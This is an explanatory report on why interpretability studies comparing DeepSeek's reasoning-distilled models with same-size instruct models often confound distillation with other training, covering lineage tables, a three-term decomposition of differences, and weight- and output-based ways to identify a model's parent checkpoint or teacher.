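# Comparing reasoning-distilled models with instruct models they were not trained from

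## What reasoning-distilled models are and what they are compared with

A reasoning-distilled model is a language model that learned to work through problems at length by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. The best-known examples are six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 together with its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Researchers have used them since to study how reasoning training changes a network internally. Often they compare one of the six with an ordinary chat model of the same family and size, find that the two networks differ, and attribute the difference to reasoning training. But DeepSeek trained only one of the six from that chat model. Each of the other five only shares an ancestor with the chat model it is compared with, so a difference between them can come from the later training of either model.

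### How the models are made

A language model consists of numerical weights, often billions of them, that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Training changes the weights in stages. Developers save the weights at the end of a stage as a checkpoint, and anyone with a copy of the checkpoint can train it further. A model's lineage is the sequence of stages and checkpoints that led to it.

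Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models DeepSeek used for four of its six distilled models, pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on 18 trillion tokens (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions in the same style.

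A developer can then continue pretraining on narrower material. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Qwen team further trained its Qwen2.5 base models, at three sizes, on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics drawn from web pages, code, exam questions, and a good deal of text written by earlier Qwen models. The resulting math-specialized models are still base models. On the model card for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (7B means seven billion weights), Qwen recommends the model for completing text and as a starting point for fine-tuning, and points people who want to chat to a separate version.

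Instruction tuning turns a base model into an instruct model. The developer fine-tunes the base model on example requests paired with good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning that favours the answers people or a scoring model prefer. The Qwen2.5 team used over a million examples, followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning. The resulting chat model with seven billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is often used in comparisons.

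DeepSeek's kind of distillation is also fine-tuning on examples, but a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the examples. The student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, including the long working-out with its false starts and second checks, and has no access to the teacher's internals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several responses, kept only the correct ones and filtered out those that were hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. It added roughly 200,000 more on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, partly from the data it had used to tune an earlier chat model. The full set has 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. DeepSeek trained each student on it for two or three passes and applied no reinforcement learning afterwards.

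"Reasoning training" is therefore a slightly inaccurate name for this stage, since more than a fifth of the samples teach general behaviour. Even a comparison that isolated the stage perfectly would measure the effect of the whole mixture.

A fine-tuning run's starting checkpoint is the exact set of weights it begins from. DeepSeek lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting checkpoint for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the most relevant of the six models here. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, an attempt to reproduce that model in the open, started from a variant of the same checkpoint.

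### What an internal comparison is

In an internal comparison, a researcher runs two models on the same text, then records and compares what happens inside them. The simplest things to record are the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next at every token. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen models, each list has 3,584 entries. A researcher can subtract one model's list from the other's, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from each.

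In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used probes in this way on seven models of the Qwen2.5-7B family, including both base models, both instruct models and DeepSeek's distilled model. They measured how accurately a probe could pick the right answer from the network's state before the model wrote anything. Later training changed the probe's accuracy by less than five points in most cases, while the accuracy of the written answers improved much more. On a true-or-false version of competition mathematics problems, the largest gain over the base model was 10.75 points for the probe and 49.05 points for the written answers.

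Other studies compare learned features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognizable, such as the model checking its work. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests whether adding vectors for different kinds of reasoning step to a base model can reproduce a reasoning model's abilities. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76 percent of the performance gain on average. It recovered far less for distilled models, which suggests that the two kinds of training change a model in different ways.

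A third object of comparison is the attention head, the part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens feed into the current one. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) analyzes attention in DeepSeek's distilled models and also uses activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

Deleting parts of a network is a cruder intervention than patching. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from its distilled counterpart, then tested both on grade-school word problems. Losing early and middle layers hurt both models badly, with accuracy falling by 0.6 or more (on a scale from 0 to 1) at the worst points. The distilled model lost slightly less accuracy when the removed layers were deeper in the network.

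Some studies of model internals don't need a second model. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) compares a distilled model's responses to 200 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt asks for detailed reasoning and the other for concise reasoning. Lineage can't affect this comparison because the weights are the same on both sides. However, the comparison shows only how the model behaves under the two instructions, not which stage of training produced that behavior. To find that out, a researcher needs a comparator, which is a second model to measure the distilled one against.

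### One comparison followed through

To learn what reasoning training changes inside a 7-billion-parameter model, a researcher might compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though the first was not trained from the second. Both models have 28 layers, a hidden size of 3,584, and 28 query heads per layer that share 4 key-value heads. The same code therefore runs on both, and the researcher can subtract layer 20 of one from layer 20 of the other.

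She gives both models the same worked mathematics problems. At layer 20, she finds a direction along which their activations differ sharply, exactly where a solution goes back to check an earlier step. She concludes that reasoning training created this direction.

DeepSeek's distilled model and the two Qwen instruct models all descend from the pretrained base model Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen team instruction-tuned that base to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Separately, they continued training it on the trillion tokens of mathematics to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they then tuned for mathematical question answering to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train its distilled model.

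Qwen2.5-7B is thus the nearest common ancestor of the researcher's two models, the last checkpoint that their histories share. To get from her comparator to her distilled model one has to go back up through instruction tuning, then down through the mathematics, and only then through distillation. For the activations at any given layer and token this can be put as simple arithmetic:

distilled − instruct = (distilled − math base) + (math base − base) − (instruct − base)

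The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the change that came with distillation, which is the quantity she wants. The second is the effect of the extra mathematics, and the third is the effect of instruction tuning. She measured the left-hand side, so the first bracket could be large, small or even zero at her particular direction, provided the other two make up the rest.

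She would find it hard to argue that the other two are probably small, at least for the mathematics. The distillation set holds about 4.3 billion tokens, so three passes over it come to some 13 billion, and the mathematical corpus is more than seventy times as large. Token counts are a poor guide to how much training changes a network, since a short run on unfamiliar material can change it a lot. The counts therefore don't show that the mathematics changed the network more than distillation did, but nobody should assume the opposite without checking. One might expect a trillion tokens of mathematics to affect a direction that becomes active when a solution checks a mathematical step.

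She mistook matching architecture for matching lineage. Architecture is the layout of the network, including the number of layers, their width and the number of heads. If two models share an architecture, their activations have the same shape, so you can subtract one from the other. You could do this even with two networks trained from different random weights on different texts, but nothing would tie the five-hundredth number in one to the five-hundredth in the other. Lineage is a model's training history. If the comparator is the checkpoint from which distillation started, both models share all the training before that point, so any difference between them must come from the training that followed.

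A lineage mismatch occurs when the comparator is not the distilled model's starting checkpoint. Mismatches vary in degree. If the researcher had used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the mismatch would have been milder, because that model was trained from the same starting checkpoint as the distilled model. Both models share the extra mathematics training, so the differences between them come only from the distillation and from the Qwen team's own tuning.

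The two networks do differ at layer 20, and she may well be right that distillation is the reason, but her evidence doesn't show that it is.

### Why researchers use these models and reach for the instruct version

DeepSeek's models are practical to study. DeepSeek published their weights, which researchers need for internal measurements. The models range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so a laboratory can choose one that fits its hardware or repeat an experiment at several scales. All six learned from the same set of teaching examples, so a difference between two of them does not come from different examples. They also reason well for their size. DeepSeek reports that the 7B model solved 55.5 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. The company offered the models to the research community for studying how extended reasoning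 works.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on the 7B, 14B and 32B models to see how early in the reasoning they could decode the final answer. Successful probes could do so early at all three sizes, but most of the 14B probes failed, possibly because their training was unstable. The 7B model started from a math-specialized base and the two larger models from general bases, so the 7B and 14B models differ in the type of base as well as in size.

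Some of the confusion about the comparator comes from DeepSeek's own wording. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* claims that the distilled models surpass "their original instruction-tuned counterparts", which could be read to mean that each was trained from an instruct model. According to the appendix, only the 70B model was. Other papers seem to have inferred a model's training history from its architecture. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a study of how to detect machine-written Chinese text, correctly says that the 7B distilled model has the architecture of Qwen2.5-7B, but adds that it has the same pretraining data and differs only by distillation. This omits a trillion tokens of mathematics that the model was trained on before distillation. The omission matters little in a paper about detection, but it could affect the conclusion of a paper about what reasoning training does to a network.

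*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) argues explicitly for comparing distilled models with instruct models. A distilled model has learned to respond to requests as well as to reason, so some of the differences between it and a raw base model will come from its ability to chat. The paper therefore paired all six distilled models with instruct versions, and held that any remaining difference in behaviour must come from the reasoning patterns the distilled model had learned.

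The mathematical instruct versions were a good choice for the 1.5B and 7B comparisons, because with them every instruct model either shares its distilled partner's starting checkpoint or, in the 70B pair, is that checkpoint. In the other five pairs, the instruct model was tuned separately, with examples and rewards that were not used to train the distilled model. If the two models in one of these pairs behave differently, the cause may be something the distilled model learned from DeepSeek-R1 or something the instruct model learned from its own tuning.

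## Finding out which model a checkpoint was trained from

DeepSeek published which checkpoint DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from, so the researcher who compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could have found the right starting checkpoint in a few minutes. The first place to look is the developer's own paper, followed by the model card (the descriptive page published with the weights) and then the configuration file. Tests on the weights or outputs come last because they take more work and each gives only part of the answer.

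### The developer's paper

An appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* lists each of the six distilled models with its starting checkpoint and its initial learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The table below adds the last two columns, which give the instruct model a researcher would usually pick as the comparator and the training that separates this comparator from the starting checkpoint.

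| Distilled model | Starting checkpoint | Initial learning rate | Usual instruct comparator | Source of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Instruction tuning and mathematics pretraining |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning and mathematics pretraining |
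| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None |

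DeepSeek describes the remaining settings once for all six models. Each model was trained for two to three passes over the roughly 800,000 samples, in batches of 64, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The learning rate fell gradually to a tenth of its initial value. If every sample took one place in a batch, a pass took about 12,600 steps and a full run took about 25,000 to 38,000. DeepSeek doesn't specify which models had two passes and which had three.

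DeepSeek labels its column of starting checkpoints "Base Model", although one of them is an instruct model. Many developers use the phrase to mean whatever checkpoint a fine-tuning run began from. It can also mean a model that has only been pretrained, which is how this report has used it so far. The phrase "trained from the base model" is therefore ambiguous, and the reader needs the checkpoint's exact name to tell which meaning is intended.

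The names of the distilled models don't fully identify their parents, so the table is still needed. "Distill-Qwen-7B" omits the version number and the word "Math", and "Distill-Llama-70B" doesn't show that its parent was an instruct model from a later Llama release than the 8B model's parent. The same name can also appear in more than one experiment. In a separate appendix, DeepSeek describes applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to test a reward for staying in one language, but the public weights had no reinforcement learning after distillation.

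### Three classes of mismatch

The distilled 70B model is usually compared with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the checkpoint it was trained from. Subtracting that checkpoint's activations from the distilled model's leaves only the change that came with distillation. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has the same architecture but a different training history, so subtracting its activations would not isolate that change.

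The 14B, 32B and Llama 8B models started from general base models, and their usual comparators were tuned from those same bases. Here the comparison picks up one extra term:

distilled − instruct = (distilled − base) − (instruct − base)

A feature that appears only in the distilled model could be something that distillation added or something that instruction tuning removed from the comparator.

For the 1.5B and 7B models, the difference also includes the mathematics pretraining, so it is the three-term sum worked out earlier for the 7B pair.

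These classes correlate with model size. The two smallest distilled models have the most extra training between them and their usual instruct versions, and the largest has none. If a comparison of all six pairs found that the internal difference shrinks as the models get bigger, this would not establish that distillation changes small networks more than large ones, because lineage alone could produce the trend. The learning rate is another possible cause, since it is five times higher for the 1.5B model than for the 70B.

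She also can't study only the 70B model and apply the result to the others. That model was trained with a lower learning rate, and it could already follow instructions when distillation began, so it had less to learn from the general part of the training set. Even if distillation changed it very little, that might not be true of a 7B model that started from a raw mathematical base.

### Model cards and configuration files

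DeepSeek repeats the six pairs in its model card for *DeepSeek-R1*, so a reader can check one list against the other. In the card's introduction, however, DeepSeek describes the distilled checkpoints more loosely as "based on Qwen2.5 and Llama3 series" (the Chinese code-hosting site GitLink keeps a copy of the card, titled *DeepSeek-R1*). This is true of the families, but someone who reads no further will probably take the 7B model's parent to be Qwen2.5-7B.

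A good model card names the exact checkpoint the model was trained from, including any modification. For example, Hugging Face lists the parent of OpenR1-Distill-7B as a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a higher RoPE base, the constant that sets how fast the model's position encodings rotate from one token to the next.

Cards written by companies that only repackage a model are less reliable. NVIDIA's card for the 7B distilled model correctly lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base. A repository also titled *DeepSeek-R1*, which prepares the same model for AMD hardware, lists Qwen2.5-7B instead, and nothing on its page would alert a reader to the mistake. When two cards disagree, the developer's own card should settle the question.

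The configuration file records the settings needed to run the model, such as the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size. It is useful for ruling out parents, because fine-tuning does not normally change the number of layers or their width, so a model with 28 layers did not come from one with 32. But it can't distinguish between parents with the same layout, such as the four 7B Qwen2.5 models discussed so far. The tags on an early copy of DeepSeek's repository page for the 7B distilled model include the architecture, "qwen2", and the paper's number, but no parent.

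Differences in minor settings don't rule out a parent either, because DeepSeek reports that it slightly changed the configurations and tokenizers (the components that cut text into tokens) of the models it started from. In March 2025, a user named AlexWuKing asked in *about the "model_max_length": 16384* why this setting was 16,384 in the distilled model but 131,072 in what he called the original, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The distilled model was trained from a different model. The setting is also a poor guide to how it was trained, since DeepSeek allowed samples of up to 32,768 tokens, twice the number in the file.

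### Wrong origins in published papers

The same mistakes appear in papers. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder*, the Chinese text-detection study mentioned earlier, missed the 7B model's mathematics pretraining. It cites DeepSeek's model card for the size of the distillation set, and the same card lists the correct parent model.

The omission changes how to interpret one of the paper's results. The researchers included the distilled model to test whether reasoning distillation helps in detecting machine-written text. They adapted both models to the task in the same way, with three sizes of add-on weights, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at every size. At the largest, it reached 95.94 percent accuracy, against 92.93 for the distilled model. Distillation would be the only possible cause of this three-point loss if the paper's account of the lineage were correct, but the trillion tokens of mathematics in the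 real lineage are an equally plausible cause. Qwen (2024) advises against using its mathematical models for other tasks.

*Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (Wu and Luo, 2026) is a more confusing case. Wu and Luo trained a model to pick out companies, dates and sums of money in financial text. They describe "DeepSeek-R1-8B" as a distilled model based on Qwen2.5, with 36 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, and cite the *DeepSeek-R1* paper for this. But the only 8B model in that paper was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a smaller vocabulary, and Qwen2.5 has no 8B model.

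Wu and Luo may have used a different model altogether. In May 2025 DeepSeek updated its large reasoning model as DeepSeek-R1-0528 and distilled it into a small one, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Since then "R1 8B" could refer to either of two models with different architectures, parent models and teachers. Qwen3-8B does have 36 layers, which points to the newer model, but they never give the full name of the release.

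The size of their improvement depends on which model they started from. Before they added a further training trick, their model scored 0.901 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.894 for Llama3-8B and 0.833 for Qwen3-8B. The closest baseline is Llama3-8B if they started from the Llama-based model, which makes the gain 0.007, and Qwen3-8B if they started from the Qwen3-based one, which makes it 0.068, almost ten times as large. Neither baseline is the exact parent, so neither gain measures the effect of distillation, and a reader can't tell which one is relevant.

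The parent of the newer 8B model is easy to get wrong. DeepSeek names "Qwen3 8B Base" in its model card, and LM Studio's *deepseek-r1-0528-qwen3-8b* (2025), a download page for people who run models on their own computers, repeats this. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead describes the model as "based on Qwen3-8B". Qwen3-8B is a separate model, which the Qwen team made by training the base further, and it can also reason at length before it answers. If a researcher took it for the parent, both models in her comparison would have had reasoning training, and she could learn very little about the effects of such training from a small difference between them.

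### Distilled models that did start from an instruct model

Some reasoning-distilled models were trained from the instruct model of the same size. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) wanted to tell from a distilled model's output whether a given question had been in its training set. They made their own distilled models by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on three public collections of reasoning examples, s1, s1.1 and LIMO. For the s1 data, they chose this student because the earlier s1 work had used it.

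The models made in this way were trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so a comparison with that model shows only the effects of the later training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has the same size and architecture, but DeepSeek trained it from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. A comparison between it and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct therefore also reflects the effects of instruction tuning.

The name of a dataset doesn't identify the parent model either. Zhang and colleagues ran further experiments with instruct models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and anyone can train a new student on s1 or LIMO. In a series of open reasoning models such as OpenThinker, each release needs to be checked separately because a project can change its starting checkpoint between versions.

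### Comparing the weights

Sometimes no document names the parent, or two documents name different ones. If the weights are public, a researcher can compare them with those of each possible parent. Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the weights, so a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent.

Suppose that DeepSeek had never published the origin of its 7B distilled model. A simple version of the test would go as follows.

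1. List the candidates whose layers have the same shapes. Here these are Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.
2. Leave out the table that turns tokens into numbers, in case the developer changed the tokenizer.
3. For each candidate, subtract every remaining weight from the matching weight of the distilled model, square the differences and add them up. The total is the squared distance between the two models.
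4. Rank the candidates by distance. The closest is the best guess at the parent.

To see why the closest should be the parent, think of each stage of training as an arrow from one set of weights to the next. In a space with billions of dimensions, two arrows with nothing in common are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. Write *a* for the length of the arrow for distillation, *m* for the mathematics pretraining, *i* for the tuning that made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and *j* for the tuning that made Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The squared distances from the distilled model are then roughly:

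- to Qwen2.5-Math-7B: *a*²
- to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct: *a*² + *j*²
- to Qwen2.5-7B: *a*² + *m*²
- to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: *a*² + *m*² + *i*²

The true parent has the shortest distance to the distilled model because every other candidate either had a training stage that the distilled model never had or lacks one that the distilled model had.

The assumption that the arrows are perpendicular is weakest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Both the Qwen team and DeepSeek taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to answer mathematical questions, so their two arrows may point partly the same way. A second calculation helps here. Let **d** be the full list of differences between the distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and **j** the same list for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Then compute

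*c* = (**d** · **j**) / (**j** · **j**)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This number is the share of the Qwen team's tuning that is also present in the distilled model. If DeepSeek had started from the mathematical instruct model, the distilled model would have inherited all of that tuning and *c* would be close to 1. If DeepSeek started from the mathematical base, *c* should be close to 0, or somewhat higher if the two kinds of training overlap. At exactly 0.5 the two candidates are equally far away, and the ranking in step 4 can't choose between them.

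The test can only identify a parent that is on the candidate list. If the real parent was never released, its closest public relative will rank first and look like the parent. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which was trained from the other, although release dates usually can. The distance also doesn't measure settings that are not weights, so two checkpoints that differ only in their RoPE base have a distance of zero. The calculation doesn't identify the teacher either.

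### Comparing the outputs

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that identifies the teacher using only text. They designed it for an outside auditor who suspects that a model learned from another company's outputs but has no access to the model's weights.

The auditor chooses a set of prompts and a pool of possible teachers, then collects answers to every prompt from the suspect model and each candidate. Software replaces each word in the answers with a tag for its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts every sequence of three, four or five consecutive tags. These counts capture sentence structure but little of the subject matter. A candidate's profile is the average of these counts over all its answers. SCOUT then discards the 15 percent of sequences whose frequency varies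 least across the pool, because sequences that every candidate uses equally often don't help distinguish them.

Next it measures how far each of the suspect's answers is from each profile. These raw distances can mislead, because a candidate with a very ordinary style will be close to everybody. SCOUT corrects for this by treating the other candidates as if they were suspects too:

*Z* = (average of [suspect's distance − other candidates' average distance on the same prompt]) / (spread of the other candidates' distances)

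A low *Z* means the suspect is closer to this candidate than expected from the rest of the pool. The auditor names the candidate with the lowest score, or none if the second-lowest score is too close to it.

Jang and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B distilled models, twelve public models that other groups had made by training those two further, and the two Qwen2.5-Math checkpoints that DeepSeek started from. They used two sets of mathematical prompts and two of ordinary conversation. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all fourteen distilled models every time, and never as the teacher of either starting checkpoint. Ten of the twelve later models had been through reinforcement learning or similar training with no new text from DeepSeek-R1, so that training evidently had not removed the teacher's style.

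The researchers also trained small students from known teachers. SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the pool, SCOUT correctly named no teacher in all 38 cases.

Identifying the teacher by its style works less well when the candidates include its close relatives, such as successive releases of one model, because their styles are too similar to tell apart. Further fine-tuning on other text can also remove the traces of an earlier teacher, so failing to find a teacher is not evidence that there was none.

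For someone choosing a comparator, the larger limitation is that SCOUT does not identify the starting checkpoint. DeepSeek's six distilled models all had the same teacher, so even if SCOUT worked perfectly, it would return "DeepSeek-R1" for each of them, whether the model started from a mathematical base, a general base or an instruct model.

The same paper does show that using the wrong starting checkpoint can make a measurement much less accurate. DistillDetect, one of the methods that Jang and colleagues compared with SCOUT, measures how distillation changed the probabilities a model assigns to text, so it needs the earlier checkpoint as a reference. With the correct Qwen2.5-Math checkpoint and mathematical prompts, it identified the right teacher for all twelve of the later models. With DeepSeek's distilled model as the reference, it was right for only three. That reference had already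 learned from DeepSeek-R1, so most of the change that the method measures cancelled out.

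## What separates a distilled model from the instruct model of the same size

The researcher in the earlier example now knows that DeepSeek trained its 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. To find out what she measured when she compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, she can trace both models back to their common starting point and list every change made to each since then. Besides the distillation, the two models differ in a trillion tokens of mathematics training, instruction tuning, the position-encoding setting, and the tokens that mark conversation turns.

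### The gap as a sum of three changes

The arithmetic from the earlier example works for any number that she can measure on each model separately. With Qwen2.5-7B as the general base:

distilled − instruct = (distilled − math base) + (math base − general base) − (instruct − general base)

Suppose the number is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a probe can tell, from the activations, that a solution is about to go back and check an earlier step. The following scores are invented. The distilled model gets 0.70, the instruct model 0.40, the math base 0.60 and the general base 0.35. Then

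0.30 = 0.10 + 0.25 − 0.05

Distillation accounts for 0.10 of the 0.30 gap between the first two models. The other 0.20 was already present in the model DeepSeek started from. A researcher who tested only the first two models would have credited the whole gap to reasoning training.

The comparison can also understate the effect of distillation. If the instruct model had scored 0.70 and the other three scores had stayed the same, the gap would have been zero (0.10 + 0.25 − 0.35). She would have concluded that reasoning training has no effect here, although distillation would still have added the same 0.10.

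The sum works only for quantities measured on one model at a time, such as probe scores, average activations and test accuracies. Cosine similarity compares the activations of two models, so a similarity of 0.9 between the distilled and the instruct model does not split into three smaller similarities.

Distillation added the 0.10 to a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. The same training samples might have added more to Qwen2.5-7B, which had more left to learn. They might also have added less, if the extra mathematics training is what makes the samples easy to learn from.

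### The mathematics pretraining

Yang and colleagues built the mathematical corpus in two rounds. In the first, they trained a classifier to find mathematical pages in large web crawls, removed near-duplicates, and used a small Qwen2 chat model to score the remaining documents for quality. They then used a much larger chat model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to extract questions and answers from the documents and write new ones. They trained an earlier series, Qwen2-Math, on the resulting 700 billion tokens. In the second round, they used the best chat model of that series to write more problems and solutions, and collected more web documents, books and code, especially in Chinese. The corpus grew to over a trillion tokens, and they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on it.

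The "math base" was trained on a large number of worked solutions by a chat model that had been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. This is close to distillation, though the solutions are presumably shorter and tidier than DeepSeek-R1's. A researcher who finds a problem-solving feature in the distilled model therefore can't assume that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 introduced it.

The general base model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also trained on mathematics. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* states that its general pretraining data included training data from Qwen2.5-Math. The second bracket therefore measures a large increase in mathematics training over what Qwen2.5-7B already had.

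Test scores give a rough idea of what the additional math training did. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scores 49.8 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 55.4. On the science and engineering part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score falls from 72.3 to 67.8. At 1.5B, the MATH score rises from 35.0 to 49.8 and the MMLU science and engineering score falls from 54.8 to 51.3. The scores for the general and math models come from separate reports and the prompts may differ, so gaps of a few points are imprecise. But the 1.5B model's gain of almost 15 points on MATH is too large for prompting alone to explain, and it came before any distillation.

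### The comparator's own training

The third bracket is what the Qwen team did to turn Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team first fine-tuned the base on over a million example answers, in two passes, with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. It then used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. The team built about 150,000 pairs from the fine-tuned model's own answers to questions in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following. In each pair, the better answer had passed the team's checks and the worse one had failed. In the last stage, the model wrote eight answers to each question, a second model scored them, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average for that question.

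Much of this instruction tuning is reasoning training. The million examples include step-by-step solutions from Qwen2.5-Math and 70,000 new logic questions that the team used to teach deductive, inductive, causal and other kinds of reasoning. The instruct model scores 75.5 on MATH, compared with 49.8 for its base model. The prompts may again differ, but the 25.7-point gain is several times the 5.6 points that the extra mathematics pretraining added at this size.

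A comparison with the instruct model subtracts all of this. If DeepSeek and the Qwen team both taught their models to set out a solution in steps, both models will have the feature for it and the difference will be close to zero. The comparison leaves only what DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning has that Qwen's lacks, which is narrower than reasoning as a whole.

The subtraction can also create differences. The Qwen team rewarded conciseness, among other qualities, in the last stage, whereas DeepSeek's samples run to thousands of tokens. If the researcher finds a direction that separates long deliberation from brief answers, she cannot tell from her data whether distillation pushed one model toward long deliberation or the conciseness reward pushed the other toward brief answers.

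Judging by learning rates, distillation may have moved the weights further than this instruction tuning did. DeepSeek's initial learning rate for the 7B model was 8 × 10⁻⁵, about eleven times the highest rate in Qwen's fine-tuning stage, 7 × 10⁻⁶. But the learning rate is only one factor in how far the weights move, and a later section covers direct measurements.

### What the distillation set contains

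The first bracket, the one she wants, is also mixed. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks down the 804,745 samples by domain. The last column below gives each domain's share of the tokens, calculated by multiplying its number of samples by their average length.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
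| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

Mathematics and code make up over nine-tenths of the training text, so studies of "reasoning" in these models are mostly about those two subjects. The general samples are numerous but short, making up only about 6 percent of the tokens, so their influence on training depends on whether the loss was averaged over tokens or over samples.

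The first four rows add up to 626,933, slightly more than the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples DeepSeek reports in its text. The text includes some software-engineering material, such as program repair and web development, in the other 200,000 samples, but the table may count it as code.

For some of the non-reasoning samples, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, write a chain of thought before the answer. Samples for simple messages, such as greetings, have no chain of thought, so the student also learns when to reason before answering. Other non-reasoning samples are questions about the model itself, and the student learns an identity from them. When asked to introduce itself, the 7B model replies that it is DeepSeek-R1.

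The reasoning samples also carry a particular style. DeepSeek removed solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. At an earlier stage, it had also trained the teacher on examples written as first-person thinking, with reflection on earlier steps, because users found this more engaging. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style of the reasoning mainly reflects the company's own engineering choices. A feature that activates on "Wait, let me check" may therefore represent either the checking or the manner of speaking, since the two always appeared together in the training data.

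### How the models encode position

Attention does not account for word order by itself. An attention head sets how much the current token draws on an earlier one by comparing two lists of numbers, the current token's query and the earlier token's key. Without added position information, the result would be the same whether the earlier token was two places back or two thousand.

Qwen and Llama models use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, for this. Each head in the 7B Qwen models works with queries and keys of 128 numbers, which RoPE treats as 64 pairs. Each pair is a point on a plane, and RoPE turns the point around the origin by an angle that grows with the token's position. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, give the angle per token for pair *i* as

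θᵢ = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

where *d* is the size of the head, here 128, *i* runs from 0 to 63, and *b* is the RoPE base. The query and the key both turn, so only the distance between them affects their comparison. At a distance of *m* tokens, pair *i* contributes

|*q*ᵢ| |*k*ᵢ| cos(*m*θᵢ + φᵢ)

to the attention score, where φᵢ is the angle between the query and the key before any turning. The first pairs turn fast and are sensitive to small shifts in position. The last ones turn very slowly, so they can register that two tokens match even when the tokens are far apart.

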